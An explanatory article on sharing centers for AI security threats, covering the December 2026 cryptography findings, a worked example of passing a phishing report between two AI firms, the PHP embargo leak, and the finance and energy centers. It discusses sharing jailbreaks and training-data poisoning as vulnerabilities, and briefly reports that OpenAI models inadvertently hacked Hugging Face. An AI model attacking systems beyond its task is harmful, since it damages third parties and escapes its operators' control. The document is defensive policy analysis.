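# Information sharing and analysis centers for AI security threats

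## What a sharing center is, and how it differs from publication and secrecy

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization through which companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange warnings about attacks without publishing them. A member reports what it has seen on its own systems, and analysts at the center work out what the report means for other members and send them a warning, with rules about who may pass it on. The US government first called for such a center in 1998, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it proposed one for AI security threats, the AI-ISAC. Four months earlier, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had signed their own sharing agreement.

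A case from December 2026 shows why a company might want something between publishing a danger and keeping quiet about it. On December 5, two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, that they pose no immediate threat, and that they do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of discovery.

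Some outsiders knew more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to say which algorithms it concerned. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the web's traffic, wrote that his firm had also received a briefing.

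### Publish, keep secret, or share with a few

Publication most helps people who have systems to defend and anyone who wants to check the claim. Anthropic chose it in July 2026 for two earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publishing them carried little risk. Publication also let others check the results. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the same work, the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone given the code can confirm that it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup and is harder to check even when published. A machine-checkable proof helps,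 but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

Publishing a weakness in cryptography already in use also helps attackers, and does so for a long time. A software maker can often ship a patch within days, but replacing cryptography takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Full publication today would harm anyone who still has a slow migration ahead.

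Secrecy protects those slow movers only until someone else makes the same discovery, which may not take long. Researchers at two companies separately arrived at similar findings within a few months, and the companies noted that labs outside the US are also doing research. If a hostile intelligence service made the same discovery next, no user would have been warned. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, added that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Complete silence most clearly benefits those who want to exploit the weakness. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, therefore asked whether the NSA had known of these flaws all along, but could not answer the question.

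Sharing with a restricted group lets its members start repairs while giving attackers little to work with. The drawback is that everyone outside the group must act on partial information, and in December that drawback was considerable. On December 2 the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), declared that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which web encryption relies on, were affected. A former NSA official replied that people were reading too much into the advisories. One cryptographic engineer tried to infer the hidden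 finding from the list of algorithms that the NSA had flagged in its guidance. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose.

Soghoian feared that the panic would push organizations into a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Soghoian also believed that the experts who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke, so they could not correct the rumors.

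Some of this damage came from clumsy messages and not from the restriction itself; Caputo and colleagues describe the December 5 statements as an attempt to avoid a repeat. But the restriction itself kept anyone outside the circle from offering independent reassurance about the hidden findings. Such reassurance was possible for a different result, a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had published on November 30 after showing it to a group of outside cryptographers and the government. That publication also caused confusion, but within days independent cryptographers could say that the attack was interesting and threatened nothing in use.

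### From one center to many kinds of organization

Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings directly to the government. An ISAC gives a whole sector a standing channel for sharing such findings, with membership and rules settled before anything goes wrong.

The idea goes back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), President Clinton's 1998 directive on protecting the country's critical infrastructure, such as power, banking, telecommunications, transport and water. Much of that infrastructure was privately owned, and the directive favored voluntary cooperation over new regulation. Clinton therefore told officials to "strongly encourage" owners and operators to create a single information sharing and analysis center, and left its design to them. The center was to gather reports from companies, sanitize them by removing details that should not be shared, and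 pass them to industry and a new warning center at the FBI. It would also pass government warnings to industry.

The directive suggested modeling the center on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Like the CDC, the center would have technical expertise, keep baseline statistics and a library of past cases, and have no regulatory or law enforcement role. Companies could still deal with the government directly. The directive also ordered studies of problems that such centers still face, including the liability of companies that share information, the protection of trade secrets, and the handling of facts that seem harmless individually but become sensitive when combined.

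In practice, industries built separate centers, one for each sector. A company that fitted no sector had no obvious center to join, and the White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) widened the model for such cases. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to encourage information sharing and analysis organizations (ISAOs), which may form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", or in response to a particular new threat. An ISAO can be for-profit or nonprofit, and its members can come from government, business or both. According to a White House fact sheet, an existing ISAC could count as an ISAO, and so could a single company that facilitates sharing. The order also provided for a standards organization to write voluntary guidelines for all ISAOs. Later that year, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) gave some legal protection to companies that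 share threat information.

The looser form matters for AI because the order would let frontier developers organize around a shared threat without first persuading anyone that they are a critical infrastructure sector.

### What members tell each other, and what they tell a regulator

A *threat indicator* is a technical sign of an attack, such as an internet address that someone has been using to try stolen passwords. Another company can block that address within minutes, but the indicator stops being useful once the attacker moves to a new one. An *attack technique* is the method behind the signs, such as phoning a help desk while posing as an employee who has lost a phone and needs a new password. Attackers can change addresses more easily than methods, so a good description of a technique stays useful for longer. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attack can exploit, such as a login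 page that allows unlimited guesses, and it lasts until somebody repairs it. The December findings concern vulnerabilities that are unusually slow to repair.

These categories are broader for AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit of frontier developers, runs the developers' 2025 sharing agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists among vulnerabilities jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and data poisoning, which is the planting of corrupt examples in the material a model learns from. The Forum also adds a category called "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking. This category has little counterpart in older ISACs, because members such as banks do not usually need to warn each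 other that their own products have become dangerous.

Information sharing between peers differs from incident reporting to a regulator, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, peers exchange information with one another continually and by choice, mostly in anticipation of trouble. Incident reporting starts when a specific event meets a set definition. The company then notifies an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it to, and the information flows one way. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, will often fall outside the definition, and the Forum considers voluntary channels the better place for it. The Forum also warns against mixing sharing with reporting, because companies will say less in a sharing group if taking part could trigger a duty to report.

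The Forum understandably prefers narrow definitions, since its members are the companies that would have to do the reporting. But the government's 1998 directive took a similar approach, proposing a center without regulatory or police functions. Such a center cannot stop a company from keeping an embarrassing breach to itself, so no authority can get a full count of incidents from the warnings members choose to send. A sharing center therefore cannot replace mandatory reporting as a way to count incidents.

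### What frontier developers protect, and three threats that people run together

A frontier developer's central asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, beyond the developer's monitoring. The training pipeline, meaning the data and code that produce the weights, also needs protection, because an attacker who tampers with it may change how the model behaves without stealing anything. Attackers also target safeguards such as refusals and misuse filters, and a jailbreak may require only an ordinary account and some ingenuity. An employee's credentials can give an attacker access to all of these, while customer accounts can be used for distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs at scale and against the provider's terms.

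In the December case, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Restricting the findings alone might not have been enough, because a thief who stole a model might be able to find the weaknesses again without seeing the researchers' notes.

Theft of weights, poisoning and jailbreaks are all attacks *on* AI companies, and the people who most need to hear of them work at other AI companies. Attacks made *with* AI, by contrast, have potential victims in every sector. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for such attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Britain's NCSC is more measured in *The impact of AI on cyber threat*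 (2026). It expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and to let them work at greater scale, without changing much about what they want. A developer may spot this misuse in its users' accounts, but a group of AI companies would need help to reach the potential victims.

AI can find flaws in other people's software or mathematics without any attacker being involved. Whoever can repair a flaw should normally learn of it first, and security researchers have long given software makers time to fix flaws before publishing them. This custom works poorly for cryptographic weaknesses because no single vendor can patch a widely used algorithm. Many organizations have to act, and the sharing becomes less restricted as more of them learn the details.

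A real incident can fit more than one of these categories. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. This was both an attack on an AI company and an attack made with AI, though apparently no one intended it. It is not obvious which sharing body should have received the warning.

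### An early proposal for AI

The idea of adapting the ISAC to AI predates all of these events. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI researchers should keep publishing nearly everything. They proposed studying several alternatives, including selective sharing with trusted parties, and named ISACs and ISAOs as a somewhat similar arrangement. One of the 26 authors was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

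In the version Brundage and colleagues imagined, members would share the hazardous capabilities themselves, such as a system suited to automated hacking, whereas ISAC members exchange news of attacks. Recipients might have to show that they had sound security practices, or accept random inspections by other members or an outside agency. The 1998 directive required much less. If the group's analysis then found no harm in wider release, the work would be published, so the field would keep some of the benefit of having many people examine a problem.

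The authors also saw how a company might abuse such a scheme. They wrote that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy actually motivated by competition, and that those who withhold results should give their reasons in public. Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons in December 2026, but without the details an outsider would need to judge them. The Frontier Model Forum has taken up a modest part of the 2018 idea. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes plans to develop and share safety tools and other material that the Forum considers useful to the field but too sensitive to release publicly.

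## How a report passes through a sharing center

A warning does little good if it reaches other companies after the attacker has moved on. Yet several people have to handle a report before it goes out, and any of them can delay, distort or leak it. In a hypothetical case, two rival AI companies, Alder and Birch, belong to the same sharing center, and someone starts stealing passwords from Alder's engineers.

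### From detection to submission

At 09:00 Alder's security team confirms the attack. Several engineers have received text messages saying that their login has expired, with a link to a copy of Alder's sign-in page. The fake page lets the attacker in by relaying whatever the engineer types, including the one-time code, to the real page. The team extracts a threat indicator from the messages and login records, the IP address of the server hosting the fake page (203.0.113.24), and writes a short description of the attack technique.

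A center can warn only about attacks that a member has noticed. A mistake at this point reaches everyone. If the attacker were renting space on a server that also hosted thousands of legitimate websites, members who blocked the server's address would also block those sites. Alder's team spends half an hour confirming that this server hosts nothing legitimate.

At 09:30 the evidence goes to a lawyer, who decides what Alder may share and with whom. The lawyer checks for personal data, confidentiality promises to customers, and anything about products or prices that rivals should not exchange. The lawyer also asks whether the theft triggers a separate duty to notify an authority. The usual failure at this step is delay, and companies can avoid much of it by approving routine categories in advance, so that a server address can go out without a fresh review. Advance approval is harder when the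 evidence is a jailbreak, because the text that other developers need to see may also be a customer's private conversation.

Next, the team removes identifying detail. Names, phone numbers and the names of internal computers are easy to delete. The web address of the fake page is harder to handle because it contains the word "Alder", which would identify the victim, but it is also a useful clue for readers. The team instead writes that the attacker uses the target company's name followed by "-login". It keeps the date of the first message so that Birch knows which records to search.

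At 10:45 Alder submits the report through the center's website and asks the center to withhold its name. The center's analysts still know who sent the report and can ask questions. A report that is anonymous even to the center protects the sender better, but nobody can follow it up, and recipients have less reason to trust it. Anonymity also works less well among a handful of frontier developers than among thousands of banks, because in a small group a few details about the victim's systems may be enough to identify it.

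### Deciding how far the report may travel

Alder also has to tell recipients whether they may pass the report on. It uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 2.0, released in August 2022, has four levels and a stricter variant of amber.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What Alder might put under it |
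|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals addressed; at a meeting, only those present | The name of an engineer who typed in a password |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know | The server address and a full account of the fake page |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know | The same report, if security firms should use it to protect their customers |
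| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels | The technique, without details of this case |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice on spotting fake sign-in pages |

According to CISA (2023), the two major changes from the previous version were adding the strict variant and replacing the label WHITE with CLEAR. The strict variant suits AI developers because some of them rent computing power from cloud companies that also serve their rivals. If such a cloud company belonged to the center and sold security services to those rivals, TLP:AMBER would let it pass Alder's report on to them, but TLP:AMBER+STRICT would not.

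Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source must make sure that recipients understand the labels, and may add restrictions. Sharing more widely than the label permits requires the source's explicit permission. A source can also invoke the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they have heard but not reveal who said it. CIRCL, Luxembourg's response team, defines a separate tag for this in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, to be used, for instance, when the person who reported a vulnerability does not want to be named.

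The colors specify who may see a report but not what a recipient may do with it. If Alder wants Birch to use the report only for defense, Alder has to say so in the report or rely on the center's membership contract.

### Checking the report and sending it out

An analyst at the center then decides whether the report is right. Most errors are accidental, but an attacker could report a harmless address, hoping every member will block it.

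Checking reports takes a lot of work. The security team for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, gives no verdict on a report until someone on the team has read it and tried to reproduce the problem, team member Daubois wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). Between July 1 and October 21, 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation attributes the growing volume of reports to AI-assisted research, so a center for AI companies should probably expect the same.

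Analysts can also be right about an attack but wrong about how it happened. On October 23, 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to newly announced flaws in PHP. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm that the attackers had used those flaws to get in, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. If a center had sent the first statement to its members, some would have spent those two days looking in the wrong place.

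Analysts also add information the sender could not know, a step called enrichment. In the example, the analyst finds that the same server hosts fake sign-in pages for three other AI companies, including Birch. That makes an innocent explanation very unlikely, and it means the center can use Alder's report to warn the rest of the sector.

At 13:00 the center sends the warning out in two forms. Security staff get a readable summary, and their software gets a record in STIX, the standard format for machine-readable threat reports. *What is STIX?*, an introduction to version 2.1, lists 18 main types of object, including attack patterns and campaigns, which users link to one another. The standards body OASIS has published tests of whether different companies' products can exchange these objects, along with recommended countermeasures, handling labels and confidence ratings. A simplified record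 of Alder's report might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Indicator |
| Name | Server hosting fake sign-in pages for AI companies |
| What to look for | Any connection to 203.0.113.24 |
| Valid | From Monday, for seven days |
| Confidence | 90 out of 100 |
| Handling label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Created by | The sharing center (original source withheld) |
| Linked attack pattern | Fake sign-in page that relays passwords and one-time codes |

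The expiry date spares members from blocking the address long after the attacker has abandoned it and somebody harmless has taken it over.

TAXII is a standard for delivering threat descriptions written in the STIX format. A TAXII server keeps these records in collections, and each member's software fetches new ones over an encrypted web connection. Members can submit records the same way, and a center can restrict each collection to certain members. CISA's automated exchange with companies also uses both standards.

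### What the rival does with it

Birch's software fetches the record at 13:05 and blocks the server automatically, because Birch has chosen to trust indicators with a confidence above 80. A person reviews the rest. The threshold balances the speed of automatic blocking against the risk that a wrong indicator will cut a company off from a service it needs.

Birch's staff then search the company's records from Monday onward and find that two engineers opened the fake page and one entered a password. By 14:00 they have ended that engineer's sessions and issued new credentials. At 15:30 the attacker moves to another server. Birch can still act on the linked attack pattern, and it now requires its engineers to sign in with hardware security keys. These do not work on a fake page because the key checks the site's address.

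If the center had sent out hundreds of dubious alerts that week, Birch might have set its software to ignore them. A smaller member might have received the record but had nobody free to search its logs.

The last step is feedback. Birch can use a STIX object called a sighting to report that it saw the indicator on its own network and how often. The analyst can then raise the confidence rating and tell Alder that its warning exposed a break-in. Without such feedback, the center cannot know which of its alerts helped. But a sighting also reveals that Birch was a target, so Birch may want the same anonymity Alder had.

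In this example, four hours and five minutes pass between Alder's confirmation and Birch's block. Electronic delivery takes only the last five minutes. People spend the other four hours deciding what they may share and whether it is true. Agreeing on the legal review in advance might save an hour, far more than a faster network would.

### Attacks on models that are hard to put into the format

Password theft is an easy case because banks and power companies also deal with it, and the format already has a place for everything in the report. Suppose instead that Alder finds a jailbreak that works on its own model, Birch's model and several others.

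Unlike a server address, a jailbreak has no fixed form, since a user can often reword it and get the same result. Alder could send the exact text as a pattern to search for, but Birch would then catch only people who copied it word for word. To protect its models, Birch needs to know which models and versions the jailbreak worked on, how many times it was tried and how often it worked, whether paraphrases also worked, and what the model produced. None of the standard STIX objects represents an AI model or a prompt. Alder could put these details in a free-text description, but Birch's software could not act on it.

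A digital fingerprint is often not enough to identify tampered training data. It can identify a known file of corrupt examples, but changing a single character gives the file a new fingerprint, and developers routinely filter, reformat and combine their data before training. Birch would also need to know where the corrupt examples came from, when they appeared, what behavior they produce, and whether a particular phrase triggers that behavior. Birch might have trained on the examples months ago, and blocking the source would not repair the model.

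Developers could extend STIX, which allows custom fields and objects, and OASIS includes extensions in its advice on best practice. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, extended STIX for ATT&CK, its widely used catalog of attack techniques. MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification* represents each technique as a standard STIX attack pattern but adds custom objects, such as one for an attacker's tactical goals. An extension helps only if the recipient's software can read it. A handful of frontier developers could probably agree on one more easily than thousands of banks could.

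A shared list of names for attacks would be a start, and MITRE already has one. Its ATLAS catalog is the AI counterpart to ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computers. ATLAS has numbered entries for techniques such as jailbreaking, prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into a model's input) and poisoning training data, along with case studies of how attackers or researchers have combined them. If Alder and Birch both use the ATLAS number, they at least know they are discussing the same technique, but Birch can't determine from the number whether its own model is vulnerable to this particular jailbreak.

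In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 companies added AI Incident Sharing, a way to share actual cases. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and participating organizations receive protected, anonymized data about incidents others have reported. This collection can reveal patterns over months and help companies decide which defenses to build. It is less suited to a case like Alder's, where the warning is useful for only a few hours.

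Even with better formatting, a working jailbreak would be riskier to share than the address of a criminal's server, because Birch could use the jailbreak in an attack but could do little harm with the address. Alder might therefore describe the general method under TLP:AMBER+STRICT and give the exact text only to named safety engineers, under TLP:RED. Birch would then have to wait for those engineers to build a defense.

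### Keeping reports inside the group

A center first protects against leaks by choosing who can join. It can ask applicants to prove that they belong to the sector, sign a confidentiality agreement and name everyone who will have access. Some AI companies could be both victims and offenders. For example, a developer suspected of distilling its rivals' models needs warnings about stolen passwords as much as anyone, but its rivals will not want it to learn how they detect distillation.

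A center can deal with some of this through access tiers, sending the password warnings to all members and the reports on distillation to only some. Microsoft has used a similar approach in its program for giving security companies early details of flaws in its products. In 2025, amid suspicion that a member had leaked details of a serious flaw, it stopped giving some Chinese companies working attack code and gave them more general descriptions instead.

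In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese firewall maker, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the same program for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Expulsion depends on finding out who leaked, which gets harder as the group grows. Expulsion also leaves the expelled company's customers less protected. In a center with only a few frontier developers, expelling one could deprive the others of much of the information they receive.

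Outsiders can also cause a leak by attacking the center itself. Its records show which weaknesses members have not yet fixed and which attacks they have detected, so an intruder could learn where to attack and which methods to abandon. Government systems face the same risk. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, although CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. If an AI center also stored jailbreaks that still work, it would be an even more attractive target. A center can limit the damage from a breach by deleting expired records and leaving the most dangerous material with the company that found it.

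### The PHP leak of October 2026

In October 2026, a large group of companies tried to keep two critical flaws in PHP secret until everyone could install a fix. The group was temporary and not an ISAC, but it depended on the same kind of restricted sharing. It kept the secret for about ten weeks but lost control of it two days before the planned release.

The security firm Calif reported the more serious flaw on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, according to the PHP Foundation. Either flaw could let an outsider run code on a website's server. The PHP team prepared a fix and gave it in advance to the companies that distribute PHP, so that their users could update as soon as the flaws were made public on October 22. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 companies were involved.

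*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws' catalog numbers began circulating on forums and social media at around 15:00 UTC on October 20, along with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. One person who had posted them later apologized and said they had not known of any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The numbers had reached this person without the restriction, and a color label can get lost in the same way when somebody copies a line from a report into a chat.

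Other breaches came from companies that knew the rules. Daubois (2026) wrote in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws while noting that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

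The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. It did not release the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. At 07:41 that morning, one distributor, Chainguard, published its own repaired version. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

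*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that several security companies had confirmed attacks in the wild and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Adermann replied that the companies had seen only probes and failed attacks. The two also disagreed about whether Chainguard had told the group promptly. Barnes sided with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing and that no embargo could last under Lorenc's standard. PHP's own notice, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), had reserved the right to release early if there was "evidence of active exploitation", but it reserved that right for the PHP team. A center with many members would likewise need to settle beforehand who decides on early release and what counts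 as evidence.

Lorenc's account also suggests that this kind of secret is getting harder to keep. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc said, Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. Lorenc had reason to stress how easy this was, because it was part of the case for releasing early. Even so, a group that hides a flaw's details may now also have to hide which product contains it.

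After the leak, website owners had a warning but little reliable advice. Daubois found that the most repeated remedy applied to only one of the two flaws. He also found that none of the write-ups he had read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's advisory listed first for the more serious flaw. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. The flaws were serious enough that some might have done so even after an orderly release.

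It is less clear how much the leak helped attackers. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and so three days before the numbers began to circulate. The PHP team had found no working attack when it released the fixes. SC Media UK reported that by October 26 one laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts and a researcher had recorded successful attacks on deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there was no sign of widespread exploitation. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

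## The finance and energy centers

The companies in the PHP embargo worked together on a single fix and argued about the rules while the plan was failing, whereas banks and power companies have had standing centers since 1999. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) belongs to its members and keeps regulators out of its channels. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the power grid and penalizes companies that break them. Both centers have lasted more than 25 years, so either arrangement can evidently work, but E-ISAC has had more difficulty reassuring its members' lawyers.

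### A center that banks pay for and run

FS-ISAC is a nonprofit based in Reston, Virginia, with more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Under its *Operating Rules*, full members must be regulated financial firms or the sector's trade associations. Security vendors and companies that run security for banks can take part on separate terms, with less access. A US community bank or credit union with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only warnings critical to the whole sector.

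FS-ISAC's rules bar regulators and supervisors from its channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own agency's systems. A bank can therefore tell other banks about a break-in without its examiner seeing the report. FS-ISAC still receives government reports, and it keeps two liaisons at CISA and two in a British program run by the NCSC. It shares a member's information with government partners only if that member agrees.

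FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023) explains that dues rise with a firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by criteria such as assets and revenue. ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, a collection of the center's tax filings, shows revenue of $50.9 million in 2024. Almost 98% came from program services, the category that includes dues, and none came from donations. Revenue averaged roughly $10,000 per member, although a global bank presumably pays many times what a credit union does.

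Health-ISAC, the health sector's center, publishes its prices, which show how steeply dues can rise with revenue. It charges $2,400 a year to an organization with revenue under $100 million and $30,000 to one with revenue of $10 billion to $15 billion. The larger organization has at least 100 times the revenue but pays 12.5 times as much. All members get the same benefits.

At FS-ISAC, by contrast, larger firms also get more services. The top tier has unlimited logins to the library of alerts, and the next five tiers get 100, 75, 50, 25 and 10, according to FS-ISAC. Automated feeds are included in the upper tiers and cost extra in the lower ones. Security chiefs from the top four tiers hold a confidential meeting every month.

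Larger members also have more control over the center. Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*, which reproduces the 2024 tax filing, lists nine membership tiers, and members in the top five elect the board. A smaller member's representative can win a seat but cannot vote in the election, and no member can veto the board's decisions. The firms with the most say also pay the most and probably detect the most attacks, so the center has good reason to keep them content.

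The 2024 filing lists 113 employees and expenses of $45.9 million, a little under half of which went to pay and benefits. Membership income has not always covered costs, and the center lost money every year from 2018 to 2021, a total of about $13.5 million. At the end of 2020, its liabilities exceeded its assets. Revenue rose from $32 million in 2021 to $45.4 million in 2022, and the center has run surpluses since.

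For part of that lean period, FS-ISAC's payroll included executives of a second, much smaller center. Eight of the largest US banks had set it up in 2016 to work on dangers to the whole financial system, and it later became independent. So even though the sector already had a large, established center, its biggest firms wanted a smaller group for their most sensitive work. A center for frontier developers would start at about that size.

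### Trust groups inside the center

FS-ISAC divides its members into "communities of interest" because few security officers would describe an unfixed weakness to 5,000 firms at once. Some communities bring together one kind of business, such as insurers, payment companies, exchanges or community banks. Others are for people with the same job, such as catching dishonest insiders. The communities had about 24,000 individual members in 2025. The center can also limit an alert to certain tiers, regions or communities.

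The *Operating Rules* protect firms that send in information. Alerts in the library leave out the name of the firm that supplied the information unless it has agreed to be named. Information without a label counts as TLP:AMBER, so a confidential report does not become public because someone forgot to label it. A firm that leaves the center must still keep the center's material confidential. Members also have a secure chat service, and an employer can obtain copies of its own staff's posts but not those of other firms' staff. That suits banks, whose compliance departments have to monitor employees' communications.

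After becoming chief executive of FS-ISAC in September 2025, Valerie Abend met more than 200 members and partners, and their biggest concern was the growing risk from critical technology suppliers. If thousands of banks rely on the same cloud company, one break-in there can affect them all. FS-ISAC now holds calls within hours after an incident is announced. It also has a program that lets important suppliers, including Google Cloud and the internet company Akamai, reach the whole sector directly during an incident. Members may tell each other that a supplier has a problem, but the center's competition rules forbid them from using its forums to recommend a boycott.

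Member committees set a cyber threat level for each of three world regions. All three levels stayed at "Guarded" throughout 2025, except when two rose briefly because of the hacking group Scattered Spider and hostilities in the Middle East. Because the levels change so rarely, they don't help banks much with daily decisions. Banks need the alerts themselves for that.

The center also runs exercises, ranging from tabletop discussions to technical drills and a simulated large-scale attack in which firms carry out their actual procedures. In October 2025 it held a crisis exercise in Bilbao on post-quantum computing, and that year its members published a timeline for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Banks therefore had at least a plan to work from when Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings in December 2026.

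### An applicant for twelve jobs

According to FS-ISAC's 2025 review, two of its intelligence reports on North Korean IT workers helped a member firm identify a threat actor who had applied for 12 developer and engineering jobs there. These workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, which earns money for the North Korean government and may give it access to the employers' systems.

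Twelve applications may go to 12 different hiring managers, none of whom has much reason to be suspicious. With a description of the attack technique such applicants use, the security team can search all 12 applications for signs of it.

FS-ISAC tells this story in one sentence, in a publication meant partly to attract members. It does not name the firm or say whether an ordinary background check would have caught the applicant anyway. FS-ISAC describes its intelligence in general as coming from members and enriched by its analysts, but it does not identify who supplied the information for these two reports. In the same review, a member credits the center with sharing news of a supplier's data breach before the press reported it. Both accounts are plausible, but they don't establish how often this happens.

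The case applies to AI companies better than most banking examples do, because a frontier developer also hires engineers, and an engineer's login might give access to model weights. The developer could use the same description of the fraud without disclosing anything about its models.

### The finance sector's work on AI

FS-ISAC's working group on AI risk published guidance in 2025 on future uses of AI. In March 2026, FS-ISAC (2026) announced a new strategy with four priorities: supply chains, geopolitics, fraud, and emerging technologies such as AI and post-quantum cryptography.

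The Treasury Department started its own initiative with the financial sector in February 2026. *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative* (Mcarthur, 2026) reported that the department planned to release six resources that month, developed with industry and federal and state regulators, to help financial firms use AI securely. The announcement described resources for managing risk but did not mention a new channel for warnings.

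All of this concerns banks as users of AI or as targets of people who use it. Under FS-ISAC's rules, a developer that sells models to banks would normally take part as a vendor, and vendors have no access to the library of alerts or the members' chat. If a bank found a jailbreak in the model behind its customer service and reported it to the center, other banks could learn of it the same day, but someone would have to separately notify the developer, the only company able to fix the model.

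In 2025, FS-ISAC set up a program with Google that speeds up action on members' reports of fraud on Google's platforms. A similar arrangement with frontier AI developers could let FS-ISAC pass on reports about their models without making the developers full members.

### A center inside the body that sets the rules

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC, which owns E-ISAC. NERC raises most of its money through assessments on the electricity industry, which customers ultimately pay through their bills. A utility therefore does not have to choose a tier or decide each year whether E-ISAC is worth the dues. This makes the center's income much steadier than FS-ISAC's, but a dissatisfied utility cannot cancel its payment.

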